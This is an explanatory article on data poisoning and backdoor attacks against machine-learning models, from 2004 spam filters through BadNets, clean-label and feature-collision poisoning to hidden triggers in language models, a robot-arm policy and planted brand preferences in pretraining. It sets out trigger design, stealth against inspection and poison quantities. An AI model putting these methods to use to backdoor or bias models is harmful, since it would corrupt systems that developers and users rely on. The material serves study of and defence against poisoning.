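# Training-data poisoning and backdoors: attacks on what a model learns to assume and do by default

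## What does it mean to attack a model's learned prior?

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds, changes or removes training data so that the finished machine-learning model behaves differently. The change stays in the model whenever it is used later. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, alters the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. Spammers and the researchers who studied them tried early versions of data poisoning on e-mail filters around 2004. Most of the concern today is about large language models, whose developers gather more text from across the web than anyone can read.

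A model of this sort is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the function on examples, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. When training stops, the weights normally stay fixed. Running the finished model on a new input is called inference.

Language models are trained in stages, and poisoned data can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text drawn mostly from the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens. Post-training then turns the text predictor into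 an assistant, with far less data and more care over each piece. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning on worked answers, preference training on comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Every model that learns from data has a learned prior, which is what it assumes before the input specifies otherwise. In a language model, the prior shows in answers to prompts that leave details open. For example, if a prompt asks only for a short story about a nurse, the model has to produce a name, a sex and a place of work, and it bases those choices on patterns in its training text. These assumptions hardly matter if the prompt specifies a man called Tomasz at a clinic in Gdańsk.

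Statistics has an exact version of this. Write $D$ for the training data, $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for a new input and $y$ for the output. A Bayesian learner predicts with

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

Here $p(\theta\mid D)$ is the plausibility of each setting of the weights given the data, and $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ is the prediction under that setting. The integral averages the predictions, weighting each by the plausibility of its setting. A poisoner replaces $D$ with $D'$, which changes $p(\theta\mid D)$ and can therefore change the prediction for any $x$. An attacker at inference time leaves $D$ unchanged and replaces one $x$ with $x'$.

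In standard statistical terms, $p(\theta\mid D)$ is a posterior, and the prior is $p(\theta)$, the belief held before any data arrived. We call $p(\theta\mid D)$ a learned prior because the learner already holds it when a new input $x$ arrives, so it acts as a prior relative to $x$. Neural networks don't compute the integral over $\theta$. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights $\hat\theta(D)$, and the network predicts with those, so its predictions still depend on $D$.

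### A spam filter, worked through

The numbers here are invented, for illustration. A filter has seen 1,000 spam mails, 200 of them containing the word "invoice", and 1,000 legitimate mails, 20 of them containing it. Bayes' rule multiplies the overall odds of spam by the ratio of the two word frequencies:

$$\frac{1000}{1000}\times\frac{200/1000}{20/1000}=10$$

A mail with "invoice" in it is spam at odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%.

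Now an attacker gets 180 extra mails containing "invoice" into the pile marked legitimate. That pile holds 1,180 mails, 200 of them with the word, and the sum becomes

$$\frac{1000}{1180}\times\frac{200/1000}{200/1180}=1$$

Every future email containing "invoice", from any sender, gets even odds based on that word. This is a default shift, meaning poisoning that changes behaviour on ordinary inputs, without anyone having to add a trigger to them.

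A backdoor works differently. The attacker picks a token that has never appeared in anyone's mail. A filter needs some way to handle unseen words, because a frequency of zero would wipe out all other evidence, and a common remedy is add-one smoothing: if $k$ of $n$ mails contain the word, the filter takes its frequency as $(k+1)/(n+2)$. (This is also what the integral above yields for a single word when $p(\theta)$ treats every frequency as equally likely beforehand.) Before the attack the new token has a smoothed frequency of 1/1002 in both piles and tells the filter nothing. Then ten mails containing it land in the legitimate pile:

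$$\frac{1/1002}{11/1012}\approx\frac{1}{11}$$

So the token cuts the odds of spam about elevenfold. For an "invoice" mail that carries it, the odds fall from 10 to 1 to slightly below even, a probability of about 48%. Without the token, they stay at 10 to 1. The token is the backdoor's trigger, and the favourable treatment is its payload. (Smoothing the counts for "invoice" as well would change these figures only a little.)

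The backdoor needed only 10 poisoned mails, while the default shift needed 180. To shift the default, the poison had to outweigh evidence from 220 clean mails about the word "invoice". There was no such evidence about the backdoor's token, so the poison had to outweigh only the smoothing, which adds two imaginary mails to each pile, one with the token and one without. With ten times as much clean mail, the default shift would take 1,800 poisoned mails, but the backdoor would still take about ten.

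Finally, the sender can use an inference-time attack, which leaves the filter alone and adds to one spam mail a word that is ten times more common in legitimate mail than in spam. The odds that this mail is spam fall from 10:1 to 1:1. The filter's counts don't change, so the next "invoice" mail without the extra word gets the old odds. The backdoor also used one added word and produced nearly the same odds, but the poisoner created that word's association with legitimate mail, while here the sender had to find a word that already had it.

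### Where the word "prior" misleads

The toy filter stores its base rate and word frequencies as separate entries in a table, so we can identify which number an attacker changed. A neural network doesn't store its prior and likelihood separately. It computes the answer with one set of weights, and each training example adjusts many of them at once. "Attacking the learned prior" therefore means changing what the model does when the input doesn't settle the answer, and there is no specific place in the network to look for the damage.

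Backdoors also fit the word badly because they work through conditional rules rather than base rates. In the example, ten poisoned mails moved the overall share of spam only from 50% to 49.8%, but they added a rule that mail containing this token is probably fine. The integral includes such rules, since $p(\theta\mid D)$ covers every dependence of $y$ on $x$ that the data support, conditional rules as much as base rates. But anyone who thinks of poisoning as a general bias will look for a shift in average behaviour, and a well-made backdoor produces almost none.

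Backdoors can be stronger than the filter example suggests. The filter treats words as independent evidence, so the trigger token only divides the odds of spam by eleven. If the other words in an email put those odds at 1,000 to 1, the token would lower them to about 91 to 1, and the filter would still catch the email. A neural network, by contrast, can represent a rule under which the trigger overrides everything else in the input.

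### The attacks of 2004

Researchers proposed spam filters of this kind in 1998, Paul Graham popularized them with an essay in 2002, and by 2004 most widely used spam products contained a trainable text classifier, usually a naïve Bayes one like the toy above. Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words, a trick people called "Bayes poison". Graham (2003) argued in *So Far, So Good* that a spammer can get past a Bayesian filter only by using more good tokens or fewer bad ones. The name was misleading because both methods change the mail without changing the filter's training.

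The best-known demonstration is also of this kind. John Graham-Cumming attacked POPFile, an open-source Bayesian filter, and presented the results at the MIT Spam Conference in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that adding random words to a small spam message got 0.04% of the variants delivered. He then put a web bug in each message, a remote image that revealed whether the mail had got through, and trained a second Bayesian system on the words in the successful ones. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a short list of words that would get spam past that user's filter. The attack was clever but impractical, because a spammer with millions of addresses would have had to send and track an enormous amount of mail, and switching off remote images stopped the feedback.

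Poisoning in today's sense appeared in March of the same year. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, went after the filter's probabilities themselves. Their starting point was that speakers of a language lean on a shared core of common words. If spammers stuff those words into their mail, and users go on training their filters on whatever spam arrives, ordinary English gradually becomes evidence of spam. For a single word $t$, with $S$ for spam and $L$ for legitimate mail, the filter computes

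$$P(S\mid t)=\frac{P(t\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(t\mid S)\,P(S)+P(t\mid L)\,P(L)}$$

Stuffing raises $P(t\mid S)$ and leaves $P(t\mid L)$ unchanged, so $P(S\mid t)$ rises for every word the spammers use. The filter multiplies the evidence from all the words in a message, so small increases across many words compound.

They tested this on a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages. They added two words to the subject line and 100 to the body of each spam message, drawn at random from a list of the thousand most common English words. The words on that list made up 43% of all word occurrences in the collection, so nearly any legitimate message would contain some of them. Spam precision, the share of flagged messages that really are spam, fell from 0.847 to 0.671. By rough arithmetic, that means the basic filter went from wrongly flagging some 87 legitimate messages to about 235. With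 a version of the filter that discarded uninformative words, precision fell from 0.945 to 0.845.

Stern and colleagues added the words to the test spam as well as the training spam, so the small rise in the share of spam caught, from 99.6% to 100%, could reflect changes in both the filter and the mail. The fall in precision is better evidence of a change in the filter, because it comes from legitimate messages that nobody had altered. The aim was to make the filter a nuisance to its owner, though less spam got through, which is the opposite of what a spammer would naively want.

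Stern and colleagues doubted that anyone would carry out the attack outside a laboratory. All the big spam senders would have to take part, and each had a reason to defect, because a sender who skipped the stuffing would get more mail delivered than the rest. Filters already in use also had a long history of clean mail, and the attack has less effect as that history grows. A new filter that had never seen clean data would lack this protection. As a remedy, they proposed trusting a word more if a stranger would find it harder to guess that the user uses it, which favours the names of friends over the thousand most common words.

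By 2006 Graham-Cumming had a training-time attack of his own. He flooded a filter with spam messages whose bodies each consisted of one random eight-letter string. The filter retrained itself on every message, using its own verdicts as labels, so each new string added to the spam total and lowered the relative frequency of every genuine spam word. The attack barely worked. With 341,700 junk messages, a hundred for every real spam in the test, the share of spam caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%, and 101 of the 3,417 real spams got through. Purging rare words from the database would have undone the effect.

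He concluded that Bayesian poisoning is real but either impractical or defeatable. That seems fair for e-mail in 2006, largely because each user trained a separate filter on private mail, and earlier clean messages diluted the poison. In contrast, all users of a language model pretrained on the open web depend on the same training data, nearly all of it written by strangers.

The usual chronology of poisoning attacks starts a little late. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and the first on spam classification to 2008. In 2004, Stern and colleagues ran an experiment with the same basic design as the 2008 attack.

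### What attackers want, and what they can reach

The current edition of the NIST taxonomy, published in March 2025, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a model's life at which the attack happens.

An attacker may want to degrade a model's overall performance until nobody can rely on it, as Stern and colleagues attempted. NIST calls this an availability attack. It tends to be noticed because a large drop in quality shows up in routine accuracy figures. A targeted attack changes the result on a small number of chosen inputs, for instance so that a filter rejects mail from one particular law firm. A backdoor attack changes the result wherever the trigger appears. NIST counts both as integrity violations, meaning that the model misperforms in the way the attacker intended. For generative models, NIST adds the goal of misuse enablement, which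 means getting around the restrictions a developer has placed on a system, for example with a planted phrase that unlocks forbidden answers. This category was formerly called "abuse", and the 2025 revision brought data poisoning under it, according to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*.

NIST's index has no class for bias, the goal behind most default shifts. A biased model still works, so bias doesn't belong under availability, and the change affects far more than a few selected inputs. The closest match is subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker shifts the results for a whole group of inputs that share some feature, such as every email containing *invoice*. The gap probably dates from work on classifiers, for which a wrong label is easy to define. A language model can recommend one brand somewhat too often without making any single identifiable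 error.

What an attacker can achieve depends heavily on what they can access. The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only publish material and hope that a developer collects it. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an outsider may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its content. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that public discussion interfaces, where strangers can add text to other people's web pages, are another feasible route into pretraining data. Outsiders often can't control how others label their material, which gives them a reason to use clean-label poison, examples whose labels or answers look correct to a human reviewer.

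Fine-tuning data is a smaller target and easier to reach. Developers may gather instructions and preference judgments from many people, any of whom could be the attacker. Someone who controls the training code doesn't need to change the data. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that tampers with the randomness in dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, to reduce the model's accuracy on chosen classes. An attacker with access to the weights can alter the model directly, or publish a ready-made model with a backdoor for others to build on. NIST calls this model poisoning, to distinguish it from data poisoning.

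An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals. Many real situations fall in between. Stern and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew English but nothing about any particular user's filter.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the input at the time of use, because the attacker has to supply the trigger. That is right for a nonsense token or a sticker on a road sign, but too strict for a trigger such as a date or a common topic, which will turn up in ordinary use without the attacker's help.

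Documented poisoning outside the laboratory has so far favoured attackers who could see the results. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and took it down within a day after users had taught it to misbehave. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of e-mails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier. Both systems kept updating after release, so an attacker could send poisoned data, see what changed and send more. Someone who plants text for a future pretraining run cannot see its effect until the model comes out.

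## How does a model learn a hidden trigger?

A developer who trains a model on poisoned data unknowingly installs the backdoor. The attacker supplies only examples, and the model learns the trigger through the same training procedure that teaches it its real task.

### One training run, two objectives

Write $f_\theta$ for a model with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss, the penalty for a wrong output. Let $T$ be the operation that adds the trigger to an input, and $t$ the output the attacker wants. Training on a poisoned dataset then minimises

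$$L(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\;+\sum_{x\in D_{\text{poison}}}\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),t\big)$$

The first sum is over clean inputs paired with their correct answers, and the second is over triggered inputs paired with the attacker's target. The attacker doesn't need to add the second sum to the training code, because the loss is already summed over every example in the dataset, including the poisoned ones.

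The two sums don't conflict, because clean inputs lack the trigger and so the sums never require different outputs for the same input. A model with spare capacity can therefore bring both close to zero by computing the normal answer when the trigger is absent and $t$ when it is present. A developer who measures accuracy on clean test data checks only the first sum, so high clean accuracy is no evidence that a model lacks a backdoor.

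The usual algorithm for adjusting the weights is gradient descent, and a small classifier shows what it does with a trigger. Let $c$ be the score that an input's ordinary content gives to the target class, let $z$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and let $w$ be the weight on the trigger. The model gives the target class the probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+wz)}}$$

Under the standard logarithmic loss, each poisoned example raises $w$ by an amount proportional to $1-p$. A clean example has $z=0$, so it doesn't change $w$.

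Suppose $w$ starts at zero and the content of the poisoned examples points away from the target, with $c=-3$. The model gives the target a probability of about 5%, so the push is 0.95, close to its maximum. When $w$ reaches 3, the probability is 50% and the push is 0.5. At $w=6$, the trigger outweighs the content enough to raise the probability to 95%, so the push is only 0.05 and learning has nearly stopped.

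Training on the poisoned examples also changes the weights on the ordinary features they contain. But many clean examples pair the same features with correct labels, and training on them moves those weights back. The trigger predicts the target label perfectly, and no clean example pairs it with a different label.

A neural network must first build a detector for the trigger out of lower-level features, because it has no ready-made weight for the trigger. The same error signal also drives this step.

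### BadNets

Much of the work on backdoors in neural networks goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper considers customers who pay someone else to train a network, or who download one. The attacker has to deliver the architecture the customer asked for, with good accuracy on the customer's own test images. An attacker could easily add a second network to detect the trigger, but the customer would see the extra parts. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether a standard network could do the work of both through its weights alone.

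BadNets first tested backdoors on networks that classify handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every normal image of the dataset. The attack added copies of training images with the trigger and a false label. One version made the network mistake one digit for another when the trigger was present, and was tested on all 90 ordered pairs of digits. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. A harder version made the network read every triggered digit as the next one up. It worked on more than 99% of triggered images, while average error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a network trained only on clean data.

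The better-known test used a detector for US traffic signs and a dataset of 8,612 images. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They were meant to make the network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on clean signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
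| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues fairly call the clean averages comparable, but the middle row shows that the bomb backdoor lowered accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs by twelve points. A customer with a cleanly trained network for comparison could have noticed the drop, but one who had outsourced the training probably wouldn't have such a network.

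They also checked whether stickers simply confuse networks. In a version of the attack where the yellow square led to a random wrong label, the backdoored network got 1.3% of stickered signs right, while the network trained on clean data got 82.0%. Finally, they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network had trained only on stickers pasted in digitally, but it labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence, though this was a single photograph.

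The backdoored networks contained trigger detectors. In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the corner pixels. The traffic-sign networks had no such early filters, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes. However, three groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer fired only when the sticker was present.

Something similar happens in language models, which use attention, a mechanism that sets how much the processing of one token draws on each of the others. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found that trigger words in backdoored text classifiers draw attention away from the rest of the sentence. In one example, part of the network attended to "brilliant" in a clean review but switched to the trigger word "entirely" when that word was added. Disabling the affected parts improved accuracy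 on triggered text, which suggests that they produce at least some of the backdoor's effect.

### Poison with correct labels

The false labels in BadNets make the poison easy to spot. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) tested this by hiding 100 BadNets-style poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the full set by how badly each image fitted its label. The worst 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, and anyone who looked at those could see that they were mislabelled. An attacker who expects an inspection therefore needs clean-label poison, in which the labels look correct.

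Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, had already shown that correct labels can do damage, in an attack without a trigger. Their attacker picks one future input, such as a competitor's e-mail, and wants the model to misclassify that input exactly as it arrives. The method is feature collision. Let $\phi(x)$ be the network's internal description of an image just before the final decision. Starting from an ordinary image of a dog, $x_{\text{base}}$, the attacker looks for

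$$x_{\text{poison}}=\arg\min_x\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_{\text{target}})\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_{\text{base}}\|^2$$

where $x_{\text{target}}$ is, say, a particular photograph of a fish. The first term brings the poison close to the fish in the network's internal description, and the second keeps it looking like the dog, with $\beta$ setting the balance. A human labels the result "dog", correctly. When the developer retrains the final layer, the boundary between the classes has to move so that the poison falls on the dog side, and the fish next to it crosses over as well.

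When Shafahi and colleagues trained only the final layer of a network, one poisoned image was enough for the attack to succeed. They repeated the experiment for 1,099 different targets and succeeded every time, while average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points from 99.5%. They attributed this success rate to spare capacity, since the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples and could therefore fit every example, including the poisoned one.

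A single poisoned image failed when training could change the whole network. The early layers adjusted until the image no longer resembled the fish internally, removing the flaw the attack relied on. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisoned images, each blended with a faint copy of the target. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time in making a network that had started from pretrained weights call a chosen bird a dog. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes feature collision as a heuristic and reports a different method that works on networks trained from scratch.

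Turner and colleagues introduced backdoor attacks in which the poisoned images have correct labels. Simply adding the trigger to images that belong to the target class hardly works. Even when a quarter of a class carried the trigger, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The small classifier above shows why. If the content already favours the target, with $c=+3$, the model gives the target a probability of 95% before it has learned anything about the trigger, so the push on $w$ starts at 0.05 instead of 0.95.

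An attacker can make a model rely on the trigger by making the image's content harder to learn. One method adds an adversarial perturbation, a slight change that makes a separate, already trained network misclassify the image. Another uses an image generator to blend the image slightly towards a different class. People still see a correctly labelled image, but the model can no longer rely on its content and needs the trigger to get the label right. With 75 such images, 0.15% of the training data, the perturbation method passed a 50% success rate on half the classes, with no visible change in accuracy on clean images.

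The best evidence for this explanation is the training loss. The model fitted the poisoned images as well as the clean ones, and often better. When Turner and colleagues removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout training, so the model had never learned to recognise them by their content.

The attacker can take this too far. Adding a little random noise to the poisoned images helped the attack, but heavy noise spoiled it. Turner and colleagues suggest that images with no content left teach the model to use the trigger only when nothing else is available. At test time the trigger has to override a clear picture of something else, so the model needs training images that pair the trigger with competing evidence. The attacker can also poison too many images. When every image of the target class carried the trigger, the model relied on it completely and failed on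 clean images of that class, which any accuracy check would catch.

### How much room a backdoor needs

So far "spare capacity" has been a loose phrase. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, gave it an exact meaning for problems with two classes. Let $h^*$ be the rule that labels every input correctly, $\mathcal H$ the set of functions that the learner can choose from, and $\mathcal D$ the distribution of natural inputs. The memorisation capacity is the largest number $k$ of non-overlapping sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, some $h\in\mathcal H$ satisfies

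$$h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all } x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1$$

This capacity is the number of extra rules the model can hold without making mistakes on natural data. For a backdoor, the only relevant sets are those the attacker can reach, which consist of natural inputs from a class other than the attacker's target, with an allowed trigger added. Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least one, and that no attack can meet their definition of success if it is zero. A model with capacity $k$ can hold $k$ backdoors at once.

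If a classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions and natural data occupy only $s$ of them, the capacity is at least $d-s$, because the model can put any weight on an unused dimension without changing how it classifies natural inputs. The dark corner pixel in the digit images is one such dimension. With enough unused dimensions, the attacker doesn't need to know which they are, since a random direction will lie mostly outside the dimensions the natural data occupy. The capacity drops to zero when natural data fill an entire convex region, because any flat boundary that misclassifies triggered inputs will also misclassify some natural ones. Full coverage doesn't protect every kind of model, though. Manoj and Blum give an example in which the data fill the space and the capacity is still positive, because the learner can use functions more flexible than the task requires.

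The number of poisoned examples that suffices in their theorem is of the order of

$$\frac{d_{\text{VC}}+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

$\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $\delta$ is the chance of an unlucky sample, and $d_{\text{VC}}$ (the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) measures how flexible $\mathcal H$ is. The amount of clean data doesn't appear in the formula, so the poison can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the training data. The backdoor in the toy spam filter behaved the same way.

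The theorem assumes that some available function labels everything correctly and that the learner finds one with no training errors, but real text rarely has a single right continuation. For a large network, $d_{\text{VC}}$ is also too large for the formula to give a useful estimate of how much poison an actual attack would take. The theorem's explanation still applies, though. A backdoor is possible because the model can represent functions that fit the clean data equally well but behave differently on other inputs.

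### When a stronger trigger weakens the attack

Manoj and Blum's theory determines whether a backdoor can exist, but it gives little guidance on how conspicuous the trigger should be in training. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, May 2026) finds that a bolder trigger is easier to learn, and so more effective, only up to a point.

In this model, the two classes are clouds of points with the same shape, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ (Gaussian distributions with a shared covariance matrix). The attacker takes a fraction of the training points from the second class, moves each by $\alpha v$, and relabels it as the first class, where $v$ is the trigger's direction and $\alpha$ is its strength in training. The learner fits a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights. At test time the trigger has a fixed strength $\alpha_{\text{test}}$, just as a sticker on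 a road sign has a limited size. The analysis covers the case where the number of dimensions and the number of training examples are both large and similar.

Let $h_v$ be the weight that the finished classifier puts on the trigger direction. If the learner minimises squared error and the trigger is unrelated to the real difference between the classes, then, with positive constants $A$, $B$ and $C$,

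$$h_v(\alpha)\approx\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2}$$

The weight rises at first, peaks at $\alpha=\sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls towards zero. The attack success rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,h_v-h_\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $h_\mu$ measures how well the classifier has learned the real difference between the classes, and $\sigma$ is the spread of its scores. Since $h_\mu$ keeps rising with $\alpha$, the success rate peaks and falls too. For other common losses, including the logarithmic one, Flynn and colleagues prove that the trigger weight peaks in the same way, though without so simple a formula.

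In the small classifier from earlier, the trigger had to raise the poisoned examples' score by about 6. If the trigger has strength 1 during training, its weight has to grow to 6. If it has strength 10, a weight of 0.6 gives the same lift, so the error disappears and the weight stops growing. When the attacker later uses a sticker of strength 1, it raises the score by only 0.6. A very faint training trigger also fails, because it would need a weight so large that the penalty prevents it.

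A strong training trigger also improves accuracy on clean data, because the model can easily fit the poisoned examples separately, and they do less harm elsewhere. When the trigger is faint, the model treats the poisoned examples like ordinary data with wrong labels, which distorts its weights on ordinary features. A trigger does the most damage in the direction where natural data vary least, which is close to Manoj and Blum's unused dimensions.

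Flynn and colleagues tested the predictions on two classes of CIFAR-10. A linear classifier followed the theoretical curves closely, and a ResNet-18, a standard deep image network, showed the same peak over 25 runs with 5% poison. Turner and colleagues had reported a compatible result in 2019. They trained with a faint trigger and tested with a fully visible one. Wherever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the visible one worked almost always. The theory covers only linear classifiers and two classes. It is also unclear what $\alpha$ would mean for text, because a word is either in the prompt or not.

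### Who can set a trigger off

In an image, the trigger is nearly always something the attacker adds. Triggers in text are more varied, and who activates the backdoor depends on which trigger the attacker chooses.

| Kind of trigger | Who activates it | Accidental activation |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | Someone who knows it and can get it into the input | Almost never |
| Sentence structure | Anyone who writes that way, or an attacker who rewrites a request to fit | Depends on how common the structure is |
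| Style or emotion | Any user who writes in that tone | Common, if the tone is |
| Topic | Everyone who asks about it | Whenever the topic comes up |
| Date | Every user from that date on, if the model can see the date | None before the date |
| Ordinary text supplied by the victim | The victim, for example through a company name in every prompt | Routine |

A rare string suits an attacker who will use the system in person, and testing is very unlikely to trigger the backdoor. The triggers in the lower rows suit an attacker who will never use the system again, because the victims supply them, and a coding agent might do so by reading a particular file path. These triggers also make the backdoor easier to discover. If it activates whenever someone mentions a well-known company, somebody will eventually notice the odd behavior. The more common the trigger, the closer the backdoor comes to a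 default shift for one group of inputs.

Emotional tone is a recent kind of trigger. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who contributes a small part of a company's fine-tuning data and has no access to the model afterwards. They used a language model to rewrite instructions in a chosen tone, such as hostile or submissive, without changing the task, and paired them with a fixed response chosen by the attacker. For the instruction-following test, they poisoned 364 examples, 1% of the training set. The attack success rate across that test and two classification tasks was above 98.25% on their four main models, which have seven to eight billion weights each.

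Fine-tuning may have attached the payload to an ordinary feature these models already had, rather than teaching them to detect the trigger from scratch. Before any poisoning, emotional versions of a text already formed separate clusters in the internal representations of Llama 2, one of the four models, and removing the emotion moved them back towards the neutral ones. Liu and colleagues report controls in which no surface cue they examined fully explained the effect, though the published example of the hostile tone is full of capitals and swearing, which a model could learn instead of the tone.

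They compared their attack with earlier ones triggered by rare letters, a sentence structure, a pair of words that must both be present, a date or a topic. But in this comparison the date and topic triggers were fixed text at the start of each instruction, so they were closer to strings than to a real date or change of subject.

### A trigger word for a robot arm

The same mechanism works when the output is movement. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) attacked smolVLA, a small open model that turns camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot's joints. The task was to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square. They recorded 400 demonstrations of 15 seconds each and kept 80 for testing. They trained three models on the other 320, adding zero, one or three poisoned demonstrations. Each poisoned demonstration had a trigger word at the front of the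 instruction and replaced the real movements with the same joint position at every step. They ran each model 120 times on the physical arm, 30 times with clean instructions and 90 times with the trigger word at the front, in the middle or at the end.

| Poisoned demonstrations | Success, clean instruction | Success, trigger word present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
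| 3 | about 50% | 0.0% |

The result for three poisoned demonstrations is convincing. When the trigger word was present, the arm locked into a fixed position and never completed the task. On held-out recordings, a score from 0 to 1 measured how closely the model's joint commands matched the human demonstration. The score was 0.17 with the trigger word and about 0.94 without it.

The evidence that even a single poisoned demonstration does harm is weaker. In the model trained without poison, adding the trigger word cut success from about 50% to 27.8% (about 25 of 90 runs), presumably because the model had never seen an instruction like that. With one poisoned demonstration, success fell further, to 6 of 90 runs, but the joint-command score stayed at 0.94, so the arm was moving roughly correctly and missing, not going to the planted position. Bühler and Schutera also trained only one model at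 each level of poison, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

Every poisoned demonstration had the trigger word at the start of the instruction. With three such demonstrations, the backdoor worked just as reliably when the word came in the middle or at the end, where it had never appeared during training.

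## Can poisoned data change what a model does by default?

A default shift changes the model's answer for everyone who asks a relevant question. To cause one, the poisoned data has to outweigh the clean data on that question, as the 180 "invoice" emails did in the toy spam filter.

The same arithmetic applies to opinions. Suppose $n$ passages in a corpus compare two car brands, and a share $q$ of them favour brand A. A model that learns to predict text does best by giving each continuation the probability with which it occurs in the training data. If an attacker adds $m$ passages that all favour A, that probability becomes

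$$r=\frac{qn+m}{n+m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=n\,\frac{r-q}{1-r}$$

If opinion starts out evenly split and the attacker wants 75% for brand A, then $m=n$. A corpus of a billion documents might hold only 1,000 such comparisons, so 1,000 poisoned documents, or one in a million, would be enough. The size of the whole corpus matters much less than the amount of clean text on the question. Real networks don't keep a separate count for each question, and reviews, news and other text about the two brands also affect their answers, so the formula is only a rough guide to how many documents an attacker needs.

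### Brand preferences planted in pretraining

Graf and colleagues, who identified public comment sections as a route into pretraining data, also trained models to test whether such comments would affect them. They used three pairs of rival companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first company on grounds such as safety, cost or comfort. They used 40 of these as poison and kept 20 for testing.

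The researchers pretrained models of five sizes from scratch on web text, with about 40 tokens per weight. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on clean chat and safety examples.

The test compared two answers to the same question, $y_A$ and $y_B$, which were identical except that the company names had changed places. A model counts as preferring the attacker's company if

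$$\log p(y_A\mid x)>\log p(y_B\mid x)$$

A model with no preference would score around 50%. The clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points higher each poisoned model scored than a clean model of the same size.

| Weights | Pretrained, 0.001% | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
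| 65M | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

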